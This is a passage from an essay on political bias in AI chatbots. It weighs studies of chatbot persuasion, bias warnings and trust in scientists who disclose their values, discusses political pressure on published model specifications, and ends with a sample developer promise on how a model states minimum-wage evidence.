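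Anthropic's hope that people "across the political spectrum" will rightly see Claude as fair needs the same limits. The company recognises that what is appropriate on divisive topics may vary between regions and cultures, but it doesn't say which spectrum it means. Any promise to give views space according to how widely the public accepts them also has to specify whose acceptance counts.

### Whether disclosure excuses bias

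A developer that publishes its value judgments might feel free to make worse ones. The federal order nearly allows this, because it exempts judgments that users can find out about.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) cites earlier work in which partisan models moved people's opinions toward the model's bias, even when that bias contradicted their existing views. Recognising the bias did little to reduce the effect, though knowing more about AI beforehand helped modestly.

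An explicit warning seems to work better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in Britain talked with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position. Everyone talked with the same chatbot, and only the notices they saw differed. Disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. Learning what a chatbot is trying to do may be more useful than noticing that it leans to one side, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

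Warnings can also make people discount true claims. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot challenged people's misconceptions about policy. People who got the stronger message about its political bias rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to repeat the exercise. A general label such as "this model may be biased" could therefore make people discount a model's accurate answers as well as its slanted ones.

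Developers should therefore use disclosure to supplement even-handed rules, not to replace them. If a developer announces that its model requires 80 percent certainty for one side's claims and 95 percent for the other's, the model is still biased. Disclosure alone is a reasonable defence only where the developer had no even-handed option, as when choosing between two poverty lines that each have serious defenders.

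### Pressure on published rules

If developers published a list of disputed terms, any government or lobby could see which entry to challenge. The BBC has faced this kind of pressure for years over a single word. Developers may face more, since they sell to governments and need their permission for many other things.

Vague promises also attract pressure. Before the January 2025 deletion, David Sacks, Donald Trump's choice for AI adviser, had described ChatGPT as "programmed to be woke", Xinhua notes. When OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec that February, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company, wrote that he wouldn't be shocked if its timing or framing involved some "trying to impress the new administration". Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reports that he hadn't yet read it in full and that OpenAI denied any political motive.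 Outsiders could debate OpenAI's motives because the document was public, whereas they wouldn't have known about a change to an unpublished guideline for graders.

OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change by forcing it to be explicit. They do, but they don't stop a government from openly forcing a change. The company also exempts legal compliance from its pledge that localisation won't override its main principles, so a country could in effect rewrite the rules by passing a law. OpenAI does commit to being open when it significantly adapts its models' behaviour to local laws. People could check that commitment if a record of changes named the country and the law behind each one. A developer could also require any new term to pass the replacement test, which would give its staff a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on who is asking.

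### Whether admitting values costs trust

Psychologists and philosophers have tested how the public judges scientists who state their values. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, showed 494 American adults a slide from a talk by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, about bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in many plastics. Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions of the slide, Spence also favoured economic growth as a national priority. In others, Spence favoured public health or stated no values.

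On a scale from 1 to 7, people trusted Spence 0.89 points less after a statement in favour of economic growth and 0.46 points less after one in favour of public health. In a second experiment with 482 people, Spence recommended stricter or looser regulation instead of assessing the science. Here trust fell by 1.05 points when Spence favoured growth and by 0.27 points when Spence favoured public health, though the smaller drop could have been due to chance. No group in either experiment trusted Spence significantly more for stating a value, even when its members shared that value.

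The penalty was often smaller when Spence's conclusion went against the stated value. In the first experiment, people who favoured public health trusted a pro-growth Spence 1.64 points less when Spence found BPA harmless, but only 0.67 points less when Spence found it harmful. They may have suspected that Spence's support for growth had influenced the finding that BPA was harmless.

In *Values disclosures and trust in science* (2022), Hicks and Lobato repeated the first experiment with 988 people and a better-tested questionnaire about trustworthiness. Stating a value lowered Spence's rating by only 0.12 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so there may have been no penalty. When they analysed the earlier study's data in the same way, they found a drop of 0.52 points, so the method of analysis doesn't explain the difference. They suggest that the pandemic may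 have accustomed people to scientists who talk about protecting public health.

Ratings depended more on which value Spence stated than on whether Spence stated one. People rated a scientist who favoured public health 0.65 points higher than one who favoured growth. Combined with the average drop of 0.12, this implies that stating the public-health value raised the rating by about 0.2 points and stating the growth value lowered it by about 0.4. The sample had 574 liberals and only 248 conservatives, so a more representative one might have reacted differently. Spence's conclusion had the largest effect. People rated a scientist who found BPA harmful about a full point higher than one who found it harmless. Scientists can evidently lose more trust by reporting an unwelcome result than by stating their values.

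*Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* is more encouraging. It examined how American adults responded to a medical scientist's reasons for developing diagnostic AI, and it recommends that scientists share altruistic motives instead of credentials. But altruism is an easy value to admit to, and the results for Spence suggest that how much trust a scientist loses by admitting a value depends heavily on whether the audience likes it.

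None of these experiments tested the kind of statement a developer would make. Spence announced a political priority, which gives people who disagree with it a reason to be suspicious. A developer that writes "we require 90 percent certainty, whichever side a claim helps" also reveals a value judgment, but not one associated with either party. The penalty for such a statement is probably smaller, and researchers could test this by putting it on the slide.

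Even if the penalty for disclosing values turned out to be large, a developer still shouldn't claim that its model's facts are free of them. Hicks and Lobato distinguish trust from trustworthiness, since disclosing a value that was already part of a scientist's work changes how people see the scientist without changing how the work was done. The same is true of a model, and users who trust it only because they think nobody chose its thresholds are relying on a false belief.

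### A sample promise

A developer could publish the following promise about the minimum wage:

> When someone asks our model how a minimum-wage increase affected jobs, and doesn't ask for one side's case, the model will follow three rules. First, it will state an effect as fact only if our public evidence summary gives it a probability of at least 90 percent, and it will give the probability of any less certain effect it mentions, whether the effect helps supporters or opponents. Second, it will give a number for any change in employment, and specify whether the number counts jobs or hours and which workers it covers. Third, if it reports the effect on jobs, it will also report the effect on pay. We chose 90 percent because we think stating a falsehood is about nine times as bad as withholding a truth, which is a value judgment that other people may reasonably not share. We will publish every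 change to these rules or to the summary on the day we make it, with our reasons and the name of any outside organisation that asked for it. Each year an outside auditor will test 1,000 answers about effects that help supporters and 1,000 about effects that help opponents. We will have broken this promise if fewer than 90 percent of either set follow the three rules, or if the two rates differ by more than 3 percentage points.

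"Raising the minimum wage eliminated few jobs" breaks rule 2, because it has no number and doesn't specify which workers it covers. If the evidence summary puts the claim's probability at 70 percent, the sentence also breaks rule 1. If the model's answer ends there, the answer breaks rule 3 too. A model that follows the rules might write, "There is about a 70 percent chance that the increase eliminated fewer than 2,000 of the state's million jobs, and it raised pay for about 60,000 workers." A critic who thinks 70 percent is too high can look up the studies behind it and challenge the summary.
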